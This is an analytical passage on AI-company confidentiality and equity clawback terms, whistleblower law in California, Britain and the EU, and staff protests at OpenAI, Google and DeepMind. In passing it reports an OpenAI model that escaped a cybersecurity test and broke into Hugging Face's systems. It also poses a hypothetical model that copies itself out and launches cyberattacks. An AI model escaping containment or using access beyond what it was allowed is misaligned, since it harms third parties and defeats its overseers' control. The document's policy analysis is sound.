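The employees seem to have the better case, because OpenAI's reading would have let it demand almost anything from departing staff. Beth Barnes, who signed the release and later became head of research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that recent legal advice suggested the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", though an unusual term can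 still be valid.

OpenAI had a stronger legal basis for excluding people from tender offers than for cancelling their vested equity, because the agreement expressly let it choose who could sell. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally leave themselves a lot of discretion over buying back equity. Other lawyers thought OpenAI's treatment of people who joined competitors might conflict with rules against non-compete agreements. But for somebody who simply refused to sign, the new threat of exclusion was harder to challenge than the earlier threat of cancellation, and almost as frightening.

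An unenforceable clause can also silence people. The release sent disputes to private arbitration, where the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees. Suppose a lawyer tells an employee with $2 million of units that OpenAI would lose four times out of five. An employee who refused to sign would still have a one in five chance of losing the $2 million, an expected loss of $400,000 before legal fees. Many people would sign rather than take that risk, particularly if they had only a week to find a lawyer.

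### Other ways to use equity

SpaceX, which also develops AI, had terms on its shares that could affect people who had no plans to leave. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that if SpaceX dismissed someone "for cause", which usually means for misconduct, it could buy back their shares for $0. HR Grapevine (2024) reported that SpaceX could also bar people from its share sales, held about twice a year, if it decided they had been dishonest towards the company or had broken its written policies.

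Although a company has a good reason not to reward someone who stole from it, SpaceX decided for itself who had broken a policy, and an employee who warns a journalist will often have broken one on confidentiality. Mary Russell, a lawyer who specialises in stock options, told TechCrunch that excluding people from a tender offer for misconduct seemed unusual. A former employee said the terms kept people under SpaceX's control even after they left.

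SpaceX's terms would be more useful than OpenAI's to a leader who wants to keep the remaining staff quiet. OpenAI's release took effect only when someone left, whereas SpaceX's right to buy back shares for nothing makes dismissal much more expensive for the employee. An engineer who objects to an order may be willing to risk a job but not ten years of savings as well.

Unvested equity gives leaders a similar power without any unusual contract clause. Suppose an employee has a $4 million grant on OpenAI's 2023 schedule. If the company dismisses them after eleven months, they get nothing. If it dismisses them after two and a half years, they keep $2.5 million and lose $1.5 million. The company doesn't have to accuse them of anything. The threat shrinks as the grant vests, but leaders can renew it by making another grant.

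According to *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026), Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months with about $700,000 of vested equity. Under the 2023 schedule, nothing would have vested until he had been there for a year, so OpenAI must have since relaxed the rule for at least some staff. It probably did so to compete for researchers, given the perks that Curi described.

SpaceX made a smaller change when it moved a vesting date from May to April 2026, before its stock market listing. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026) linked the change to employees' worries about how much stock they could sell. Such terms weaken the threat to equity, but companies may stop offering them once AI does most of the research.

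Ho could not sell his shares until OpenAI had listed and a further waiting period had passed. He still said publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued, and advised his former colleagues to sell while they could. Holding equity they can't sell therefore doesn't keep everyone quiet, but Ho was giving investment advice, and accusing a chief executive of wrongdoing would have been far riskier.

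### What a stock market listing changes

A private company can control every sale of its shares. Anthropic gave up much of that control when it went public in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Once staff can sell on an exchange, the company can no longer punish a critic by excluding them from a tender offer.

Employees usually have to wait a little longer because of a *lock-up*, a period after a listing, often about six months, when insiders agree not to sell. Lock-ups are ordinarily meant to stop a flood of shares from pushing down the price.

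A company can let some people sell sooner than others. At SpaceX, Elon Musk and other top executives had to wait about a year to sell, according to Fortune (2026). But SpaceX also reserved 5% of the shares in its offering, worth about $3.75 billion, for buyers who might include selected employees, business contacts, and friends and relatives of its executives. These buyers had to pay for their shares but had no lock-up, so they could resell immediately if the price rose. Companies often reserve shares this way, and SpaceX's leaders may simply have wanted to thank people. Still, a listing can give leaders a valuable favour to hand out just before they lose control over who may sell.

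After the lock-up, employees who have been at the company for years gain the most freedom. Suppose an employee has $5 million of vested shares and $1 million of unvested ones. Before the listing, a company with terms like SpaceX's could threaten all $6 million. Once the employee has sold the vested shares, it can threaten only the unvested $1 million. A new employee who has only $1 million of unvested shares is no freer than before.

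After a listing, the company may still have a contractual right to recover shares or money, but it can no longer get much the same result by doing nothing. It would have to find a breach and be ready to defend its claim.

Listed shares also give employees a reason to stay silent even if nobody threatens them, because a damaging revelation could lower the price of shares they still own. Selling the shares removes that reason too. But employees who get rich by selling can also afford to retire. If those most willing to object leave, the listing may weaken the remaining staff as a check, even though each of them is freer to speak.

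### How many people stayed silent

The documents prove that OpenAI had a written power to cancel vested equity and used it to press people into signing. It is much harder to work out how many people kept quiet as a result.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* compiled an incomplete list of former staff and estimated that more than 500 may have signed non-disparagement agreements. When the post appeared, only five of them had publicly reported their release. But the estimate is based on who had left, and OpenAI never offered the agreement to some departing staff. Many who did sign may have had no criticism to make, or may have preferred to stay out of a public argument even after their release.

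Barnes gave the most detailed account of how signing affected someone. She had sold all her equity the year before and was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take it back. She couldn't recall fear of financial penalties affecting her decisions, and she had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. Signing probably did have some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who kept her promises.

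Barnes thought other pressures did more to discourage criticism. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already prevented people from using what they had seen inside a company, so the non-disparagement clause added only a ban on criticism based on public information. Companies could also retaliate informally, for example by making life harder for a critic's friends who still worked there. And many researchers wanted to be seen as neutral experts, and campaigning against a company could damage that reputation.

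This is good evidence that the clause mattered less to some signatories than the reporting might suggest. But Barnes's work depended on good relations with AI companies, so informal pressure may have affected her more than most. Someone with $3 million of unsold units might have given a very different account, and the people most frightened by the threat were probably the least likely to describe it in public.

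If fear for their equity had silenced many people, more of them would probably have spoken out after OpenAI withdrew the threat. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* suggested that this was happening, and quoted criticism from Gretchen Krueger, a former employee who had never been under the agreement and who posted the criticism on 22 May, the day before the release letters went out. Two of the company's best-known safety researchers had also just resigned, which would have prompted criticism anyway.

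A better test would compare how often former employees who signed criticised OpenAI before and after it released them from the agreement, and check whether those who never signed showed the same change. Studies of stock options and silence at ordinary companies have much more data. At OpenAI, the secrecy clause makes even the basic comparison difficult, because outsiders still don't know who signed.

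## What the law lets confidentiality agreements forbid

Laws in the United States, Britain and the European Union let employees disclose some information even when a confidentiality agreement forbids it. How much protection an employee gets depends mainly on whom they tell and whether the company has broken a law.

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works for a company that is testing an unreleased model with open internet access. The engineer thinks the model could copy itself to outside computers and carry out cyberattacks that nobody could stop. Four people know about the test, and the company's leaders have told them to leave it out of their reports. As far as the engineer knows, no law forbids the test. The engineer's NDA covers everything learned at work.

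California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. It does little for someone worried about a lawful test. In September 2025 the state adopted SB 53, which also protects some reports of lawful dangers at companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, lists OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to have crossed that line by January 2026. Others have probably crossed it since.

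### Telling a manager

SB 53 protects the engineer for telling a manager only if the engineer is a *covered employee*, meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These include a theft of model weights that causes damage and a loss of control of a model that injures someone. It isn't yet known how broadly courts will read the definition. LawAI thinks it could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the part of a safety team that works on catastrophic risks.

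Of the twenty people in the earlier example, the five security staff and the three release approvers would have a good claim to be covered. The two accountants would have almost no claim, though they might be the first to notice an odd computing bill. Contractors have no protection unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees. Early drafts of the bill included them, according to San Francisco Public Press's *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangers, so moving this work from employees to contractors reduces the number of people who can safely report what they find.

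The danger must also be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the legal definition of a *catastrophic risk*: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
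- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The engineer's fear fits this list, but the size of the harm is hard to judge because it depends on how many hospitals would lose power and for how long. LawAI worries that this difficulty will deter people from reporting, and notes that New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person. However, the engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

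The list leaves out most ways a company's leaders could misuse a model. The chief executive who wanted slanted advice for government customers would not be creating a catastrophic risk in this sense, even if the advice greatly changed the law. An employee who reported the plan would have to rely on section 1102.5 and point to a law the plan broke. Lying to the customers about what they were buying might be fraud, but an employee would want a lawyer's opinion before relying on that.

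If the company has annual revenue above $500 million, it must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Section 1107.1, as republished by Counsel Stack, requires it to give the person who reported a monthly update and to share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. It need not share a report with an officer accused in it. The engineer's warning could therefore reach the board without going through the chief executive.

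With only four people aware of the test, the channel's anonymity would be weak because the leadership would have few suspects. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company to look for the person who reported. The law also lets an employee use the channel on a good-faith belief, but protects them against retaliation only if they had reasonable cause. Someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

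### Telling a regulator

A covered employee can also report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general or to a federal authority without telling the company first. Section 1107.1 forbids a company to make or enforce any contract that prevents this, so the engineer's NDA could not be enforced to stop such a report.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) also set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. That office is not on the list of recipients for protected reports about catastrophic risks, though it may seem the natural place to send a warning about a dangerous test. An engineer who wrote there about a danger that broke no law could lose the protection.

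The test may also be less lawful than it looks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and forbids them to make materially false statements about those risks. If the company promised in its framework to test dangerous models only on isolated computers, the test breaks SB 53. Any employee, including an accountant who has nothing to do with safety, could then report it to any government agency under section 1102.5. Staff therefore have more protection at a company that has made detailed public promises, but the company's leaders decide how much to promise.

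It is less clear that a report would achieve anything. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, that the emergency services office lacks clear powers to make a company change course, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. In the speaking-out inequality, this lowers *V*, the value of speaking, even for an employee with perfect legal protection.

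The protection against punishment is stronger than many employees might expect. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can look at how the company treated other people who broke the same rules, which outsiders usually can't. The court can also block a dismissal while the case goes on, and when deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether letting the dismissal stand would frighten other covered employees into silence. This is sensible, because a leader has much to gain from punishing the first objector.

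The fines are tiny. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticised the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicted long, expensive lawsuits. LawAI thinks employees could still sue for damages. It is probably right, because section 1107.1 preserves remedies under other laws, but a court would have to settle the question.

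The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, has had a broader rule since 2011. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break this rule without punishing anybody. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from contacting its staff. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made people give up whistleblower awards.

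In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under this rule. They alleged that its agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, made them waive whistleblower awards, and banned disparagement without an exception for the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Its exit release did allow reports to agencies, and the money that the release made people give up may not include awards paid by the SEC, so the complaint probably depends more on the company's other agreements.

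Rule 21F-17 helps the engineer only if hiding the test may have misled investors. A public company must tell investors a great deal about its risks, so more of what it hides about safety could fall under securities law. Anthropic's employees have therefore had more to report to the SEC since its listing in November 2026, even if its research hasn't changed.

### The police and legislators

If the model starts breaking into other people's computers, any employee can report the crime to the police under section 1102.5. While the test is still lawful, SB 53 protects a covered employee who goes to a federal authority, which should include the FBI. It doesn't mention local police, so reporting to a federal authority would be safer.

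Legislators may be the most willing to listen, but they are among the riskiest to tell. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reported that after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026, Congressman Greg Casar said he would demand an explanation from the company. But SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. Section 1102.5 protects testimony to a public body holding an inquiry, which is different from a private conversation with a legislator. Employees of listed companies have a clearer right under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to tell a member of Congress about suspected fraud on shareholders, but to use it the engineer would again have to present a safety concern as a concern about investors.

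### The proposed federal law

Many people who want to warn about AI don't think anybody has broken a law. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) complained in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the letter, and all four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

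Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would address most of that complaint. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law and is far smaller than SB 53 requires. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law has used this wording for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

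They give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped from a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To be protected under SB 53, an employee who saw this coming would have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. Under Grassley's bill, a specific danger to public safety would have been enough.

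The bill would protect reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes over these reports into private arbitration, as OpenAI's exit release did. It doesn't cover reports to the press or to private safety groups.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors too. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act has its own version. All three were still proposals in late August 2026, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Until one passes, an engineer outside California has even less protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, unless they work in a state like New York.

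### Britain and the European Union

On paper, the engineer would have more protection in London. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report a likely danger to anybody's health or safety, if they reasonably believe that they are acting in the public interest. The danger doesn't have to break a law or threaten more than one person. The Act also protects reports of deliberate attempts to conceal such a danger, and it cancels any part of a contract that would prevent a protected report.

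A worker can tell their employer on these terms. To tell a regulator, the worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and choose a body from an official list, which gives the subjects each body deals with. The list includes members of the House of Commons. The government built the list around older fields such as workplace safety, data protection and finance, so a worker may struggle to find a regulator that covers the risk of a model copying itself.

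Disclosures to anyone else, including a journalist or a safety group, are protected only under stricter conditions. The worker must not be acting for personal gain, and it must be reasonable to tell that particular recipient. Normally the worker must also have raised the matter already, or have good reason to fear punishment or the destruction of evidence. The Act relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures. Workers can't be sure beforehand that they will be protected, because an employment tribunal decides only afterwards whether they met the conditions.

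The table shows whom the engineer could tell about a lawful danger under each set of rules.

| Recipient | California (SB 53) | Proposed federal bill | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Covered employees, catastrophic risks only | Protected | Protected |
| Regulator | Attorney general or federal agency, same limits | Protected | Protected if listed for that subject |
| Police | Federal only, same limits | Protected | Stricter conditions |
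| Legislator | Unclear | Protected | Members of the Commons, for listed subjects |
| Outside safety group | Not protected | Not protected | Stricter conditions |
| Press | Not protected | Not protected | Stricter conditions |

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, including, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors as well as employees, and LawAI notes that it extends to family members. Such protection would matter in San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The directive also protects people who go public when the danger is imminent or obvious, or when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

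An employee in the EU still needs to suspect a breach, but may find one more easily because the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Hiding a dangerous test could therefore be unlawful in the EU even if it is lawful in California. But the Act exempts much research and testing before a model goes on the market. The engineer in San Francisco could send a report through the anonymous tool that the EU's AI Office opened in November 2025, but EU law would probably not stop a Californian employer from dismissing them.

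### The Google DeepMind contracts

Some of Google DeepMind's employees in London have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google for life, even after they leave. The Washington Post reviewed one of these contracts and reported on the dispute over them in November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Many DeepMind employees, unlike OpenAI's departing staff, accepted the ban as a condition of being hired. Google has not disclosed how many people the ban covers.

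The dispute began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on saving energy in power grids. She resigned on 20 October 2026 over the company's military work (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google had agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement was already in the news, so an ordinary NDA would not have stopped her from condemning it. The ban on criticism did apply, but she spoke anyway. Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori had always been prepared to lose her job but saw being sued by Google as a different kind of risk.

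Her colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses (Ette Media, *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'*, 2026). Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some of them compared the company to the state in George Orwell's *1984* (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). Researchers had apparently signed a lifelong ban without noticing it until a colleague resigned. A clause can't frighten staff who don't remember it, so publicity about the ban may have made some of them more cautious before it made Google retreat.

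Google has partly retreated. An executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. Google's new contracts also no longer ban staff from criticising the company after they leave, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google says that staff can raise safety concerns through internal channels, and a spokesperson said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety.

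Staff want Google to remove the clause from the old contracts as well. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports one staff member's argument that if the clause isn't enforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate people. A later executive might also abandon Google's promise not to enforce it. A British court might well hold Google to that promise, but a former employee would have to be sued by one of the world's richest companies to find out. The promise also covers only people who have left, so it doesn't protect current staff who want to speak in public.

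Google's assurance gives critics some protection, because suing one after giving it would be very embarrassing. But if the company doesn't intend to use the clause, it has no legitimate reason to keep it. It could release everyone from the clause by letter, as OpenAI did for most of its former employees in 2024.

British law already cancels the clause where it would block a protected report, so a company could not lawfully use it to stop a London engineer from reporting the hidden test to a suitable regulator. The clause has the most effect on opinions. Someone who calls a lawful military contract immoral may not be reporting any wrongdoing that the Employment Rights Act covers, and Radar Digital notes that the Act doesn't protect all public criticism. Removing the clause would free staff to voice such opinions, but their duty to keep secrets would still bar them from revealing the hidden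 test to a newspaper.

### Outside experts and the press

The engineer might prefer to ask an independent safety group whether the model could copy itself, but in California this would be risky for the engineer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, commenting on the October dismissals at OpenAI, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He had no firm opinion on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, because he didn't know what they had shared or with whom.

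His doubt is reasonable. A regulator has legal duties and can face consequences for leaking a secret, whereas a private group may have neither the security to keep it nor any obligation to try. Some groups might have ties to a rival company. Anyone can call their organisation a safety group, so a law that protected disclosure to any safety group would come close to protecting disclosure to anybody. Companies might also respond by telling fewer employees about sensitive work, which would make the staff a weaker check than before.

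The opposing argument is that officials may not be able to tell whether the engineer is right. LawAI itself says that California's agencies need more specialised expertise to judge reports about AI. Without it, the attorney general's staff may ignore a serious warning or pursue a mistaken one. An outside expert could catch a mistake by the engineer in an afternoon. This would help the company too, since an engineer who learned that the fear was baseless would have nothing to report.

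The "Right to Warn" letter asks for less than its critics sometimes suppose. It is addressed to companies, not legislators, and asks them to commit to four principles:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise concerns openly, provided that they protect trade secrets
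- not to retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks in public after other processes have failed

The signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it before going public. A company could agree to all of this and still dismiss someone who gave its secrets to a group of their own choosing. So Bullock's view of the law and the signatories' view of what companies should offer could both be right.

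AI companies have begun to give access to outside experts they choose. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access for six days, though critics said METR had too little time and access to investigate properly. When a company's leaders choose the experts and decide what they see, an employee can't rely on those experts to find out about a test the leaders want to hide.

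Legislators could instead approve a few expert organisations, bind them to secrecy and protect employees who report to them in confidence. This would answer most of the objections about leaks and self-appointed safety groups, and it would give the engineer somebody to ask. Britain's list of regulators already works roughly this way for public bodies. American trade secret law has a narrow precedent too, since 2016 giving people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or an official, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law.

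The case for protecting disclosures to the press is weaker, because nobody can take back a published secret. A description of how the model escapes its controls might help someone else build one that does. Still, if the manager is part of the plan and the attorney general has no power to act, the press may be the only recipient able to stop the test. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent. A British worker who went to a newspaper after their employer ignored the same warning would have a reasonable chance of protection, while the engineer in California would risk dismissal, a lawsuit and the loss of any unvested equity.

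## How AI and technology companies have treated staff who resisted

Much of what staff can do to resist their leaders has no legal protection, so the leaders often decide how to respond. Since 2018, technology companies have given in to some protests and dismissed people after others. They have mostly given in when many hard-to-replace people wanted the same thing and the company gave up little by granting it.

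### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage, under a contract called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. Within months Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

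Google had good reason to listen to the staff who objected. AI specialists were scarce, and rivals would have hired anyone who left. The contract was also small for a company of Google's size, so cancelling it cost much less than losing a research team would have.

Google's staff changed what the company did, but the Pentagon continued the work without Google. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, took it over, as Lovely points out, and Maven later became the way the Pentagon used Anthropic's AI for classified tasks.

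In early 2025 Google dropped the part of its AI principles that prohibited applications likely to cause harm. The principles were Google's own policy, so its leaders could rewrite them without asking the people who had campaigned for them.

### The revolt that brought back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 730 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for a new AI team at Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Allwork.Space (2023).

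The board had tried to calm people down by appointing an interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to look into the dismissal. But some staff had already gone to Microsoft, as Fortune (2023) reported, and the rest did not wait for the findings.

OpenAI's employees had more leverage than any other group of AI employees has had, because the board could not have run the company with only the forty people who had not signed the letter. Signing was also fairly safe, since Microsoft had promised everyone jobs and OpenAI could hardly punish 95% of its staff.

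Many of them also stood to lose money if Altman stayed away. OpenAI had been arranging a tender offer that valued it at more than $80 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. For example, an employee might have hoped to sell $2 million of units and thought the sale had a 90% chance if Altman returned and a 20% chance if he didn't. His return would then have been worth $1.4 million to that employee on average. The sale went ahead in early 2024.

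The employees may have signed for reasons other than money. The board had explained very little, and many employees believed the company would fall apart. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, later said that staff had been led to see only two possible outcomes, his immediate return or the destruction of OpenAI. She also thought some of them were afraid of him. Colleagues could see who had signed, so by the time 600 people had done so, leaving one's name off the list may have taken more courage than adding it. The number of signatures doesn't show how many people signed for each reason.

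The staff revolt defeated the board, the only body with formal power to dismiss the chief executive. Most of the directors who had voted to remove Altman left the board. A law firm's review later found that they had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct had not required his removal. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, the staff had protected a leader from a check on his power. Their equity gave them a reason to side with him, and a leader who expects trouble from a board might want staff to hold a lot of it.

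Automation would make a revolt like this harder too. A board that could run the company with AI and thirty people would have much less to fear from the other 700 walking out. In principle, it could then dismiss a chief executive more easily, provided that the board, and not the chief executive, controlled the AI systems.

### Dismissals with two explanations

In April 2024 Google employees occupied offices in New York and California, including that of the head of the company's cloud business. They wanted Google to drop a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract that it and Amazon had signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract.

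Google said it had dismissed the employees for disrupting other people's work, and that it had confirmed each person's involvement. The protest's organisers said some of them had only been standing nearby. Most employers would punish people for occupying an executive's office, whatever the cause, so dismissing those who did is weak evidence that Google was targeting their opinions. If it also dismissed bystanders who were known to sympathise, that would be much stronger evidence.

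The protesters had far less leverage than the Maven campaigners because there were fewer of them, the contract was much larger, and Google could easily replace 50 people out of more than 150,000.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in the same month. The official reason was that he had leaked information in a planning document he shared with outside researchers about six months earlier. Aschenbrenner said he had removed anything sensitive from it. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and he said OpenAI had told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure.

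By his account, a company lawyer also asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the revolt of November 2023. If that is accurate, the leak investigation had become something close to loyalty screening. His conduct during the revolt seems irrelevant to whether a document contained secrets, though an investigator might have an innocent reason to ask about loyalty, since a disloyal person may be more likely to leak.

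OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, a senior executive, in January 2026 is even harder to judge. She led the team that writes rules for how people may use the company's products. She had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic content for adults, partly because she doubted the company could keep it away from children. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that OpenAI had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague. She called the accusation absolutely false, and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

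Which of these two explanations is right depends on whether she mistreated a colleague, not on how to read a confidentiality rule, and most of the people who know are bound to keep quiet. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also resigned with public warnings that month. Her case should not be grouped with theirs, because a person's choice to leave is not evidence that leaders punish objectors.

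### The Pentagon letters and the DeepMind union

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not agree without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and weapons that kill without human control. The Trump administration responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, a label it had previously used only for companies tied to hostile governments.

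Staff at rival companies took Anthropic's side. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter opposing the same two uses. More than 600 Google employees later asked Pichai to keep the company's AI out of all classified work. Google and OpenAI signed agreements with the Pentagon anyway, as did SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and others.

The Maven letter had about four times as many signatures as the first of these, but that probably doesn't explain the different result. By 2026, refusing such work would have meant giving up a place in a large and growing market that Google's main rivals were entering. Google had also stopped promising to avoid it. Leaders learn from a letter that some of their staff are unhappy, and they can then consider how many will really resign.

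Staff and leaders at Anthropic wanted much the same thing. Curi reported that the company's researchers complicated its later attempts to make a deal with the Pentagon. Staff opinion can therefore stop leaders from backing down under outside pressure. Employees are in a more comfortable position doing this than trying to make leaders give up something they want.

Google DeepMind's British employees tried something stronger than a letter. In spring 2026 they voted to unionise, the first staff at a leading AI company to do so. According to Lovely, who drew on The Guardian's reporting, they had three demands:

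- a commitment not to develop technology whose main purpose is to injure people
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds

DeepMind's history explains the second demand. When its founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook for twice as much money, because Facebook would not accept an independent ethics board. Google agreed to set up such a board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. The board met once, in 2015. In 2017 the founders tried to break away from Google. Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed.

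Google used equity to make leaving more expensive, which weakened resistance without anyone having to sign a promise of silence or fear a clawback. An ordinary employer trying to keep a valuable team would have done the same, and the founders may also have been glad to stay for the computing power.

Members said they might hold "research strikes" if Google refused the union's demands. They would stop work that significantly improved products such as Gemini, Google's AI model, and hide this by continuing with minor updates. Such a strike could hurt Google because managers find it hard to tell a researcher who has run out of good ideas from one who is withholding them.

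A secret strike would also be risky. British law protects strikers from dismissal only if their union holds a proper ballot and gives the employer notice, and in a secret strike it would do neither. Google would have had a good reason to dismiss anyone it caught. The tactic also depends on managers having no other source of ideas, so it becomes weaker as AI does more of the research.

If Google refuses to recognise a union, British law can force the company to negotiate with it, but only about pay, hours and holidays, not military contracts. Google still had its Pentagon agreement on 20 October, when Sofia Liguori resigned over it. The right to refuse work on moral grounds may be the easiest demand to win, because Google could grant it and keep its contracts. It might also be the most useful to a small remaining staff, because their employer couldn't dismiss them simply for declining a task.

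### Staff influence at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's staff had more success in opposing their leaders' politics. They campaigned for months to make Brockman drop his $25 million gift to a pro-AI political group. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to trace the campaign from 1 June, when Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, showed employees a post on the company's political views before it came out. Brockman's decision to back down became public at the end of September.

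Employees could also act without anybody's permission. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' political donations lined up with those of its closest competitor. Such donations carry little risk and show colleagues how many people disagree with the leadership.

OpenAI also changed its position on legislation. Curi reported that it backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill requiring independent audits. Researchers and other employees said they had helped push the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. An unnamed person close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

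An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company debated such questions a lot but based its policy on what it saw in its own technology. People close to the AI companies also told Curi that executives were reacting to political hostility and the year's safety incidents, and that they preferred to help write regulation since some was likely to pass.

All of this probably contributed. Employees have a reason to exaggerate their influence, and executives have a reason to play it down. The administration's complaint is some evidence of the researchers' influence, because someone annoyed by it had no obvious reason to flatter them. Brockman's withdrawal of a donation that his own staff had attacked is better evidence than the bills, because political pressure more easily explains why a company would accept regulation.

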